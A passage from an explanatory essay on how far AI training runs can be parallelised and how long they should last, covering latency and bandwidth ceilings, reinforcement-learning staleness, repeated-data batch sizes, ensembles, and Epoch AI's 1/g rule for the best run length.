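| One tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
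| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| NVLink between all chips and one tenth of the latency | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and one tenth of the latency | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

For dense models, lowering latency alone raises the limit 5-fold and using NVLink everywhere raises it 20-fold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because fixing only one soon leaves the other as the bottleneck. A tenfold cut in latency is about the most that anything like current technology could achieve, since an exchange between chips would then take only a few times as long as a read from a chip's own memory. According to Epoch AI, latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

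Newer chips don't always raise the limit. It was slightly higher for the A100, at 3 × 10^28, than for the newer H100, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than connection speed.

Larger groups of closely connected chips help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limit for Nvidia's SuperPOD, in which H100 servers exchange data 4.5 times as fast as usual. Chips can then split the weights so finely that they fit in the small, very fast memory on each chip. Latency replaces bandwidth as the bottleneck and limits an efficient three-month run to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, a ninth of the absolute limit. The efficient limit is lower because keeping all the chips busy makes each step three times as long as rushing a batch through would, and compute scales with the square of time. In the 2-trillion-parameter example, the efficient minimum would fall from two weeks to 30 hours. The simulated limit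 with NVLink between all chips is lower, at 4 × 10^29 FLOP, so 30 hours looks optimistic.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, one of the systems that developers have been installing since 2025, connects 72 chips by NVLink instead of eight. If nothing else changed, the bandwidth formula would raise the efficient limit 81-fold, the square of nine. But these chips also calculate about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so they run short of data sooner. If the links between racks are no faster per chip than in an H100 cluster, the formula gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for three months, ten times the H100 limit, and about four days for the 2-trillion-parameter model. This is a rough figure, because the limit depends on the fourth power of the bandwidth between racks. (Anyone who wants to try other hardware can use the public simulator that Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* describes.)

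Larger groups help less with latency. In a separate 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed nine-month runs, batches of 60 million tokens and four multiplications per layer. Within an eight-chip server, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the exchange of results, so the forward and backward passes through a layer take about 110 microseconds in total. On those assumptions, the largest possible run is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. When 2,000 chips in many servers share the multiplications, each multiplication takes 50 microseconds and the largest run falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. By the same formula, using 72-chip groups would only reduce the time per multiplication from 50 microseconds to about 42.

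Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI put the limit at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives 1.8 × 10^32 FLOP for a nine-month run, even with a batch a fifteenth of the size. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because its largest model would be deeper, with over 800 layers, and each layer would take at least three times as long as in the formula. Both estimates use the same measurement of 4.5 microseconds, so they aren't fully independent, but both put the absolute limit far beyond any run developers could afford today.

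### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows training on text, the wait between updates can be hours instead of milliseconds because the model must first attempt a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader must score the attempt. The update then makes behavior that scored well more likely.

An attempt is serial too. The model writes one token after another and often has to wait for tools, for example while a set of software tests runs. More chips make it possible to run more attempts side by side, but past a certain point they don't make any single attempt faster. *PipelineRL* (2025) gives this as a reason why adding chips to ordinary reinforcement learning brings smaller and smaller gains in speed. If each update has to wait for attempts made with the latest weights, then:

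minimum time = number of updates × length of an attempt

If each task takes the model eight hours, 1,000 updates take 8,000 hours, or 333 days. The eight hours here are the model's own time, whereas discussions of AI progress usually measure tasks by how long a person would need. A model may be much faster.

A batch takes as long as its longest attempt, and the lengths vary a lot. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained to use tools, describes a small number of attempts that take far longer than the rest. Discarding them would be a poor solution, because *DORA* (2026) argues that the longest attempts carry the most information, even though most of the chips sit idle waiting for them.

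Asynchronous training removes much of the wait by continuing to update the model while attempts are still under way. The attempts become stale, because the model has been updated several times by the time each one finishes. If training can tolerate attempts that are k updates old, k updates can take place during one attempt, and the minimum time is divided by k. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested different values and found that k = 8 worked best. That would reduce the 333 days to 42, but it requires eight batches of attempts in progress at any time, so the developer is again using more chips to save time.

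Developers differ in how they handle attempts that are in progress during an update. *PipelineRL* switches the model to the new weights in the middle of an attempt, so the later tokens are fresh. *DORA* lets each attempt finish with the weights it started with and uses the new weights only for new attempts. Solar Open 2's developers ignored tokens that were too old and kept the rest of the attempt if enough of it was fresh. This lets an attempt span more updates than the staleness limit would otherwise allow, but the model learns nothing from the ignored early tokens.

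GRPO, a common method, adds another delay because it scores each attempt against others at the same task, which means waiting for all of them to finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) makes only one attempt per task and uses it as soon as it's finished. This removes the wait for slower attempts but doesn't shorten the attempts themselves.

It is still unclear how stale attempts can be before training suffers. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per set of attempts from 4 to 16, and average accuracy fell with every algorithm. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that loosening the usual restrictions on very stale attempts let a model learn from them at first, but training collapsed midway.

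A strict limit on staleness also has a drawback. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that such a limit can bias training toward shorter, easier examples. That would work against a developer who wants a model to learn eight-hour tasks.

Evolution strategies, a different kind of training, may tolerate much more out-of-date data. They try out many slightly altered copies of the model and move the weights toward the copies that score best, without calculating gradients through the network. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, and found that accuracy fell only slightly even when every score was out of date. However, a shopping task is very different from a day of programming, and the method needs a great many attempts.

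Long tasks also yield less feedback per unit of compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. In the spring of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why progress has stayed so fast if longer tasks give less reward signal per FLOP.

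One answer, from May 2026, came from the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* He gives three possible reasons. Developers may be getting far more out of the same chips by fixing wasteful bugs. People are bad at judging the intelligence of models close to their own level, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. And models may have become more useful through other traits, such as persistence or familiarity with tools, that don't need enormous amounts of compute. (Patel's *Blog prize winners* were all essays on his other questions.)

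Goedecke offers these as possibilities and doesn't measure how much each contributes. The point about bugs is plausible, but it mainly explains how developers could make more attempts. Fixing bugs would shorten the 333 days only if it also made each attempt faster.

Recent practice suggests the time limit isn't binding yet. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes training a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters on a difficult, long coding task at the company Applied Compute. The run completed 50 updates within a day, or about one every half hour. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take 20 days.

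## When data must be repeated, longer runs on fewer chips can win

Every run discussed so far has had as much fresh text as it could use. The 2-trillion-parameter model needs 40 trillion tokens, so a developer with only 10 trillion good tokens would have to train on them four times. A 13-trillion-parameter model, the largest that can be trained in three months within the efficient limit, would need 26 passes over the same data. Repetition will probably become more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for training quadruples each year.

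In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as one pass over four times as much fresh text. Each further pass helps less, and eventually the model overfits, memorizing details of its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training.

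In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) asks how a developer who must repeat data should use chips and time, treating them as separate budgets. The answer differs from the one for fresh text because a larger batch can leave the model permanently worse.

### The best batch is small

Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on pools of 0.333, 1 and 3 billion tokens. Batches ranged from 16 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min looked for the best learning rate, number of passes and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so discourages memorization.

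For the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the pool of 1 billion tokens, the best runs were:

| Batch (sequences) | Passes | Steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The best batch, 64 sequences, is about 262,000 tokens. Two published scaling laws for single-pass training recommend batches 2.9 and 4.7 times as large for the same compute. The smaller models also did best with 64 sequences, and so did the 1.5-billion-parameter model when Min repeated the test on other samples of text. Min estimates that tuning the batch size helps about as much as doubling the unique text.

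When training makes a single pass over the data, a run with a larger batch reaches the same loss sooner but uses more compute. With repeated data, it may never reach that loss. With a batch of 512 sequences, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.124 after 8 passes, then rose to 3.198 by 12 passes. Neither more chips nor more time can bring this run's loss down to 2.977.

Large batches still win when the deadline is short. The run with 512 sequences per batch makes 8 passes through the text in 3,800 steps. In the same number of steps, a run with 64 sequences per batch makes one pass and reaches a loss of 3.397. Min compares two deadlines for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With time for about 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss, but with time for 32,000, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better than the large one on 64.

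### Why small batches help

Min attributes this to gradient noise. The errors in a small batch's gradient differ from step to step, which makes it harder for the model to fit the quirks of a text it has seen many times. With fresh text there is little to memorize, so the noise mostly slows learning.

The loss curves fit this explanation. Early on, the run with 512 sequences was behind the run with 64 because it had taken fewer steps. Later, its training loss fell below that of the 64-sequence run, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose.

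Noise can't be the full explanation, since batches of 16 sequences are noisier than batches of 64 and did worse. Min attributes the worse result to the number of steps. A run with batches of 16 takes four times as many steps per pass, and late in training the extra steps lowered the training loss without improving predictions of new text. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* also separates noise from overfitting. In its mathematical model, noise makes results vary within a pass, and overfitting comes from correlations between the gradients of different passes.

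Min's changes to the rest of the training recipe provide better evidence. If small batches help by preventing overfitting, they should matter less once something else prevents it. Min cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same table of weights for the model's input and output, and applied weight decay to that table. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered the best loss to 2.946 with batches of 64 sequences and to 3.030 with batches of 512. The smaller batch's advantage shrank from 0.147 to 0.084, and for the two smaller models the best batch size rose to 128 sequences.

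With the improved recipe, finishing sooner therefore raises the loss by less than before. The 512-sequence run now takes about 13,000 steps and the 64-sequence run 122,000, so finishing nine times sooner adds 0.084 to the loss. Stopping early adds even less. The 64-sequence run reaches its best loss after 32 passes over the data, but a run of 20 passes ends at 2.956, only 0.01 higher.

Min also tried to get the benefit of small batches while spreading the work over many chips. Adding artificial noise to large batches made training unstable. Shrinking the batch during the run, or training several copies and merging their weights, gave no better loss for the same training time. The one promising method was DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separate copies of the model for 32 steps before combining their changes. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage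 points, but it didn't consistently lower validation loss, and Min calls the result inconclusive.

### Chips and time as separate budgets

A developer with plenty of chips and time can use the recipe with the lowest loss. A developer with few chips but plenty of time can use the same recipe and get the same model later, because each chip can process its share of a batch in several portions before the weights change.

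If a developer has plenty of chips but a deadline, as an actor with pooled compute does, the best recipe may take too long. The developer then has to accept a larger batch or fewer passes, or make each step faster. If chips and time are both short, the developer has to choose the batch size, the number of passes and the division of work together. In Min's experiments, the best batch size grew with more GPUs and shrank with more time. Past a certain point, neither more GPUs nor more time lowered the loss.

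Adding chips can shorten each step without changing the batch size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,024 sequences per batch, the most efficient arrangement uses 128 GPUs with eight sequences each. Using 1,024 GPUs with one sequence each cuts the step time from 0.60 to 0.22 seconds in Min's model of H100 performance. Training is then 2.7 times as fast with eight times the GPUs, and each GPU does about a third as much work per second. For a 70-billion-parameter model, going from 4,096 to 32,768 GPUs makes training 3.75 times as fast, but splitting the model further doesn't help. These figures are projections, and Min did not run either arrangement.

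This is a better use of idle chips than a larger batch, since the loss stays the same. Communication and latency also limit it, as in the previous section.

### A run of 22.6 years

To illustrate how long the best recipe could take, Min extrapolates to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The fitted curves give 214 passes over the text with a batch of 1,536 sequences (6.3 million tokens), or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 H100s, the run would last 22.6 years.

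At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this run uses about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the compute of the 139-day run. It takes about 60 times as long because it has 136 times as many steps, each a little under half as long.

Min warns that this is an extreme extrapolation, not validated at that scale, and calls the numbers illustrative. The hypothetical model is 47 times as large as the largest that Min trained, and its pool of text is over 3,000 times as large. The batch size estimate is based on only twelve observations.

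The 22.6-year estimate also assumes an ordinary division of the work. If Min's projected speed-up of 3.75 times applied here, the run would take six years on about 49,000 H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula implies a shorter run. Assuming 80 layers, about 27,000 H100s could work efficiently, and at 40% utilization they would finish in a little over two and a half years. Either way, the full recipe would take far too long for a developer who wants a model within a year.

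The best number of passes is even less certain. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) used the Muon optimizer and one fixed recipe. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with AdamW on the same number of unique tokens, kept improving for 20 to 32 passes. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the optimizer's effect. One other difference is that Min tuned the settings that prevent overfitting, while Chai and Xiong held theirs fixed.

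Chai and Xiong also give a formula for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

Training tokens here include repeats. For 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives about 18 passes through the data, although this too is well outside the range of the experiments. The loss might keep falling after that, but a developer who stopped there would finish in under two years, even with Min's slow steps.

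Mixture-of-experts models may need to stop earlier. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), these models beat dense models with up to 16 repetitions of the data but lost to them at 32. Overfitting depended mostly on the total number of parameters, including the experts that a given token doesn't use. Min tested only dense models and lists the lack of mixture-of-experts tests as one of the most important gaps. If the result holds for larger models, the best run for a mixture-of-experts model would be shorter, but its final loss might be worse.

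### Other uses for surplus chips

If more chips can't improve a single run, an actor can use them to train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models don't communicate during training, so with eight times the chips, eight models can be trained in the same time as one.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. First they improved the single model. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to 30 times as much, larger models were always better, and the fitted curve leveled off at a loss of 3.43. (Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law under which models beyond a certain size get worse even with unlimited compute. But it describes a fixed recipe, and Kim and colleagues retuned theirs for every size.)

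Ensembles did better than any single model could. The loss approached 3.34 as the number of 300-million-parameter models grew, and three models were enough to beat 3.43. With larger models and settings chosen for ensembles, the projected limit was 3.17, which ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That figure depends on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that the team trained did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much text.

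These runs all used batches of 64 sequences. Kim and colleagues chose that size because smaller batches did better in a single-pass test, and 64 was the smallest practical size on their hardware. Min later found that 64 was also best with repeated data, though larger batches worked better for larger pools of text.

The best ensemble members usually took twice as many passes over the data as the best single model, so each run was longer. An ensemble of eight also takes eight times as much compute to use as one of its members. To avoid that, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This process, called distillation, kept 83% of the improvement. But the new model can't start training until the ensemble has finished, so anyone with a deadline has to leave time for a second run.

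More recent work also favors ensembles. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found that four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same compute. They also showed, in a simplified mathematical model with the text and the size of each member fixed, that the best number of members grows at least as fast as the best training time as compute increases.

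Some methods reduce the compute an ensemble needs without making it faster to train. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) collects many members from one or two long runs by saving a copy of the model every two passes through the data, with each new copy learning partly from the one before. With about 56 passes in total, it matched the performance of eight separate models trained for 32 passes each, or 256 in total. A single long run worked best for budgets up to about 128 passes, but a single run of 56 passes takes longer than training the eight models side by side for 32 passes each. Someone with surplus chips and little time would do better with the separate models.

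Surplus chips can also produce more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), an existing model with 8 billion parameters wrote 32 rephrased versions of each document. Training on these along with the originals worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting generated explanations into the documents instead raised this to 1.80 times, and the gains added to those from ensembles. Many chips can generate the new text in parallel. However, some of the gain may come from the generating model's own training data, which was far larger than the 200 million tokens in the experiment.

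Hiding random parts of the text during training gives a smaller gain. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict each sequence both in full and with some tokens masked, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. This takes more compute per step, which an actor with spare chips can supply.

These uses compete for the same chips. With 100,000 H100s, an actor could train 16 of Min's hypothetical 70-billion-parameter models side by side for 22.6 years, or two of them for six years with the faster steps. To finish within months, the actor would have to make far fewer passes over the data in either case, and could then choose among a larger batch, faster steps and more models.

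## Calculating the best length when hardware and algorithms improve

Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a training run can be too long. In *The longest training run* (2022), Epoch AI calculated how long a run should last.

### One divided by the growth rate

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best possible model by a deadline, T. The developer buys the chips and starts training at time S. H(S) is the computing speed that the money buys at that moment, and it grows at a continuous yearly rate g. Then:

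H(S) = H(0) × e^(g × S)

compute = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) but leaves less time. Compute is highest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

The run length L is T − S, so:

best L = 1 ÷ g

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, which makes g = ln 2 ÷ 2.46, or 0.281. The best length is then 3.6 years. Starting a month later gets the developer chips that are 2.3% better but shortens the run by a month. That month is only 1.7% of a five-year run, so the delay is worth it, but it is 4.2% of a two-year run, which is more than the better chips make up for. The gain and the loss are equal when the run lasts 43 months, or 3.6 years.

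Epoch AI argues that this calculation applies even though few developers have a fixed deadline, because competition has the same effect. Many developers start runs at different times, and of the models they release in a given quarter, the one trained with the most compute will come from the run closest to the best length. Developers who train for much longer or shorter than that fall behind.

That reply assumes that the model with the most compute wins, but the result doesn't really need a deadline. T doesn't appear in the answer, so the best length is the same for every deadline. A developer who has a goal instead of a deadline also gets the same answer. In 1999, Gottbrath and colleagues made an older form of the argument, that a long computation may finish sooner if it starts later on better machines. If a job would take W years on today's machines, then after a wait of S years it takes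 W × e^(−g × S), and:

finishing date = S + W × e^(−g × S)

The job finishes earliest if the developer waits until running it would take 1/g. If it would already take less than 1/g, the developer should start at once.

### Adding algorithms and budgets

Gains from better algorithms multiply gains from better chips, so their growth rates add. Epoch AI based the rate for algorithms on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is a growth rate of 0.541. Adding the hardware rate gives 0.822, which shortens the best length from 3.6 years to 1.2.

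Training budgets were growing faster than either hardware or algorithms were improving. Developers were spending about 2.8 times as much on training each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.03 per year, so a developer who waited could expect to have more money as well as better chips.

| What improves with time | Growth rate (g) | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
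| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

(Epoch AI's article also mentions a best length of 2.5 months in its conclusion. That seems to be left over from an error in the last scenario, which Epoch AI corrected in 2023.)

In a 2025 update, Epoch AI replaced the image-recognition figure with an estimate that algorithms improve 3× a year, and raised the hardware estimate to 1.35× a year. The new growth rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, which makes the best length 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range for algorithms is 2× to 6× a year. Combined with the smaller uncertainty about hardware, this gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the best length.

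The update leaves out growing budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, with some engineering effort. It still includes hardware progress, since money spent on chips today can't buy better ones next year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates more recently that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale, so that models that never took the same test can be compared. The gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the model's score, which is 50% when the two are equal. With hardware still improving 1.35× a year, the growth rate becomes 2.09 and the best length 5.7 months.

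If algorithms improve 3× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run should last no longer than 8.6 months. The 139-day run from the first section is shorter than that, so a developer with that goal and enough money for 100,000 H100s should start today. A developer with the same money who wants ten times the effective compute should wait. If the run started today, it would take 46 months. If the developer waited 14 months, better chips and algorithms would cut the run to 8.6 months, and it would finish in month 23.

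### Renting chips and waiting for new ones

Epoch AI's formula assumes that the developer buys its chips and that they are worth nothing once the run ends, so using them for only two months is a waste. But a developer who rents pays by the chip-hour. Renting twice as many chips for half as long costs the same and allows a later start, so a shorter run is always better until the developer reaches the parallelism ceiling, and the best length does not depend on 1/g.

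Owners who can sell their chips afterwards are in nearly the same position. If chips lose value at a steady rate, the same kind of calculation favors the shortest possible run unless that rate is more than twice g. At g = 1.40, chips would have to lose 94% of their value in a year. (This ignores the time and expense of installing a cluster and taking it apart again, which would rule out very short runs.)

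Epoch AI accepts that the formula doesn't apply to a rented run that needs only a small part of the available chips, but replies that the question is about the largest runs. This is a fair defense. A developer who already uses most of the chips available to rent can't double the number, so halving the run's length halves the chip-hours. For everyone else, 1/g is better read as an upper limit. Most developers also have other work for their chips after a run, such as experiments or serving users, which is another reason to finish sooner.

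Hardware doesn't improve smoothly either, because manufacturers release chips in generations. Epoch AI expects this to change the best length by a few months occasionally, without affecting the main conclusion. Suppose, for example, that a new generation comes out every two years and offers 1.82 times the speed per dollar, which averages 1.35× a year, while algorithms improve steadily at 3× a year. Between releases, only algorithms improve, so the best length is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If a release is due in the last 10.9 months before the deadline, the developer should wait for it and start on release day, if that leaves at least about three months for training. The best run therefore lasts from about 3 to 11 months, depending on the release date.

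### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress accounts for almost four fifths of the growth rate in the 2025 update. The best length therefore depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI called a February 2026 article on it "The least understood driver of AI progress". The formula specifically needs the rate at which a developer would get more out of the same compute by starting later.

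Some of the best evidence that progress is fast comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) how the company's models had improved since 2023. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. (The 139-day run would take almost five times that.) Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research.

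IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms. Neither gives a yearly rate that could go into the formula. Anthropic's statement that most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP also allows for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. Nesov guesses that the new methods of 2026 give about three times the effective compute.

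Some of this progress is no reason to delay, because a developer can apply the newest reinforcement learning methods to a model whose pretraining, the main run on text, began long before. 机器之心 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025 had the same pretraining loss, while their score on a broad capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A developer who started pretraining early would have missed little of that improvement. Estimates of progress from benchmark scores, like the sixfold one, include such gains, so the best pretraining length calculated from them is probably too short.

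*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the February 2026 post that collects the three estimates in the first section, accepts only the one of about 3× a year, and only as a measure of how quickly the cost of running a model falls. It rejects the other two, which concern training. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance of parameters and data, better architectures, optimizers and the like have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. If hardware improves by 1.35× a year, the best length would then be 21 months.

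The post argues that Amodei's guess of 4× a year is absurd because it would imply a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. It suggests that the guess probably counts some gains twice. When a developer buys more chips, utilization may drop from 60% to 40%, and engineers may then bring it back up to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, on top of the extra chips, would count the same compute twice. This is a good point about how to define the number. But Amodei described 4× as the rate today and thought that progress had sped up a lot since 2020, so he may not have meant to imply a 16,000-fold gain. The post's author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, considers that reading too generous.

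The 30% also leaves out improvements that a developer would gain by waiting, above all better training data. The post gives an example that includes them. In early 2019, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000. Seven years later, it cost $73 to train nanochat, a small open model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The post splits this 600-fold saving into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips and 8× from better data. The whole saving matters to someone deciding when to start, and it corresponds to a growth rate of ln 600 ÷ 7, or 0.91 per year, and a best length of 13 months.

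GPT-2 was a small model, though, and the value of an improvement can depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature added less than another tenfold.

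Most of the rest came from the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When the results are extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, this switch and the 2022 correction make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters.

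If they are right, part of the measured progress comes from growth in compute. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as runs get larger, even in a year when nobody invents anything. A developer who already uses Transformers and waits a year with the same compute gets none of that gain, so 3× a year would overstate the benefit of waiting. But if someone invents a method during that year that works best at large scale, the largest runs benefit most.

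The size of this bias depends on how far apart in time the compared methods are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the bias is small because AI companies compare new methods with fairly recent ones. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods give a gain of 3.3×. At the 2025 level of compute, the gain is only 2.5×.

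Davidson is interested in whether AIs doing AI research could lead to explosive progress without more chips. For a developer choosing a starting date, the same correction would lengthen the best run from 8 months to about 10. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he has also heard rumors of gains of 10× a year.

Some estimates are higher still. A post titled *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how fast the cost of matching existing models falls. Using its figures for several capability levels, one commenter calculates that the cost falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, and considers even that an overestimate of algorithmic progress. Developers who are catching up can also train on the output of stronger models, which a developer at the frontier can't do, so these rates are of little use for deciding how long the largest runs should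 last.

The growth rate may also have changed recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute could explain part of this acceleration, and 机器之心 notes that scores on broad capability tests have not sped up as much.

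gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump is a one-off. This matters for the formula because, when g varies, the best length is 1/g at the moment the run starts. A developer who expects a burst of improvements should wait for it, then start a run whose length suits the slower progress that follows.

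| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3× | 21 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 14 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3× | 8.6 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 7.1 months |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6× | 5.7 months |
| Rumors that Davidson mentions | 10× | 4.6 months |

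All rows assume that hardware improves 1.35× a year. The middle of the table seems the most believable, because the lowest figure leaves out data and the highest ones include gains that don't add to the benefit of starting later. Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the current rate is more likely to be above 3× than below it.

### What it costs to miss the best length

Fortunately, a developer doesn't need to know the best length very precisely. A run of length L that ends at the deadline starts at T − L, so its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−g × L). Dividing this by its value at the best length, L* = 1/g, gives:

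share of the best possible effective compute = (L ÷ L*) × e^(1 − L ÷ L*)

| Length (multiple of the best) | Months, if the best is 8.6 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 6.4 | 96% |
| 1 | 8.6 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12.9 | 91% |
| 2 | 17.2 | 74% |
| 3 | 25.7 | 41% |

Near the optimum, the share lost is about half the square of the relative error in run length, so a run that is 10% too long loses only 0.5%. Any run between 5.2 and 13.1 months long achieves at least 90% of the best result. The 139-day run achieves 85%.

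These losses are also small in calendar time. At a growth rate of 1.40, the effective compute of the best possible run quadruples every year. A run of half the best length therefore produces a model as good as the best possible one from 1.7 months earlier. For a run of twice the best length, the lag is 2.6 months. The half-length run also leaves its chips free for the other 4.3 months, but the formula gives that time no value. A developer with any other use for the chips would probably choose a run well under 8.6 months.

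Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, but the same formula shows that most of this disagreement would not seriously reduce what a run achieves. A run planned for 8.6 months still achieves 91% of the best result if algorithms improve sixfold a year. It achieves 92% if the best length is 13 months, as the nanochat example suggests. If the best length is 21 months or 4.6 months, the two ends of the previous table, it achieves 73% or 79%.

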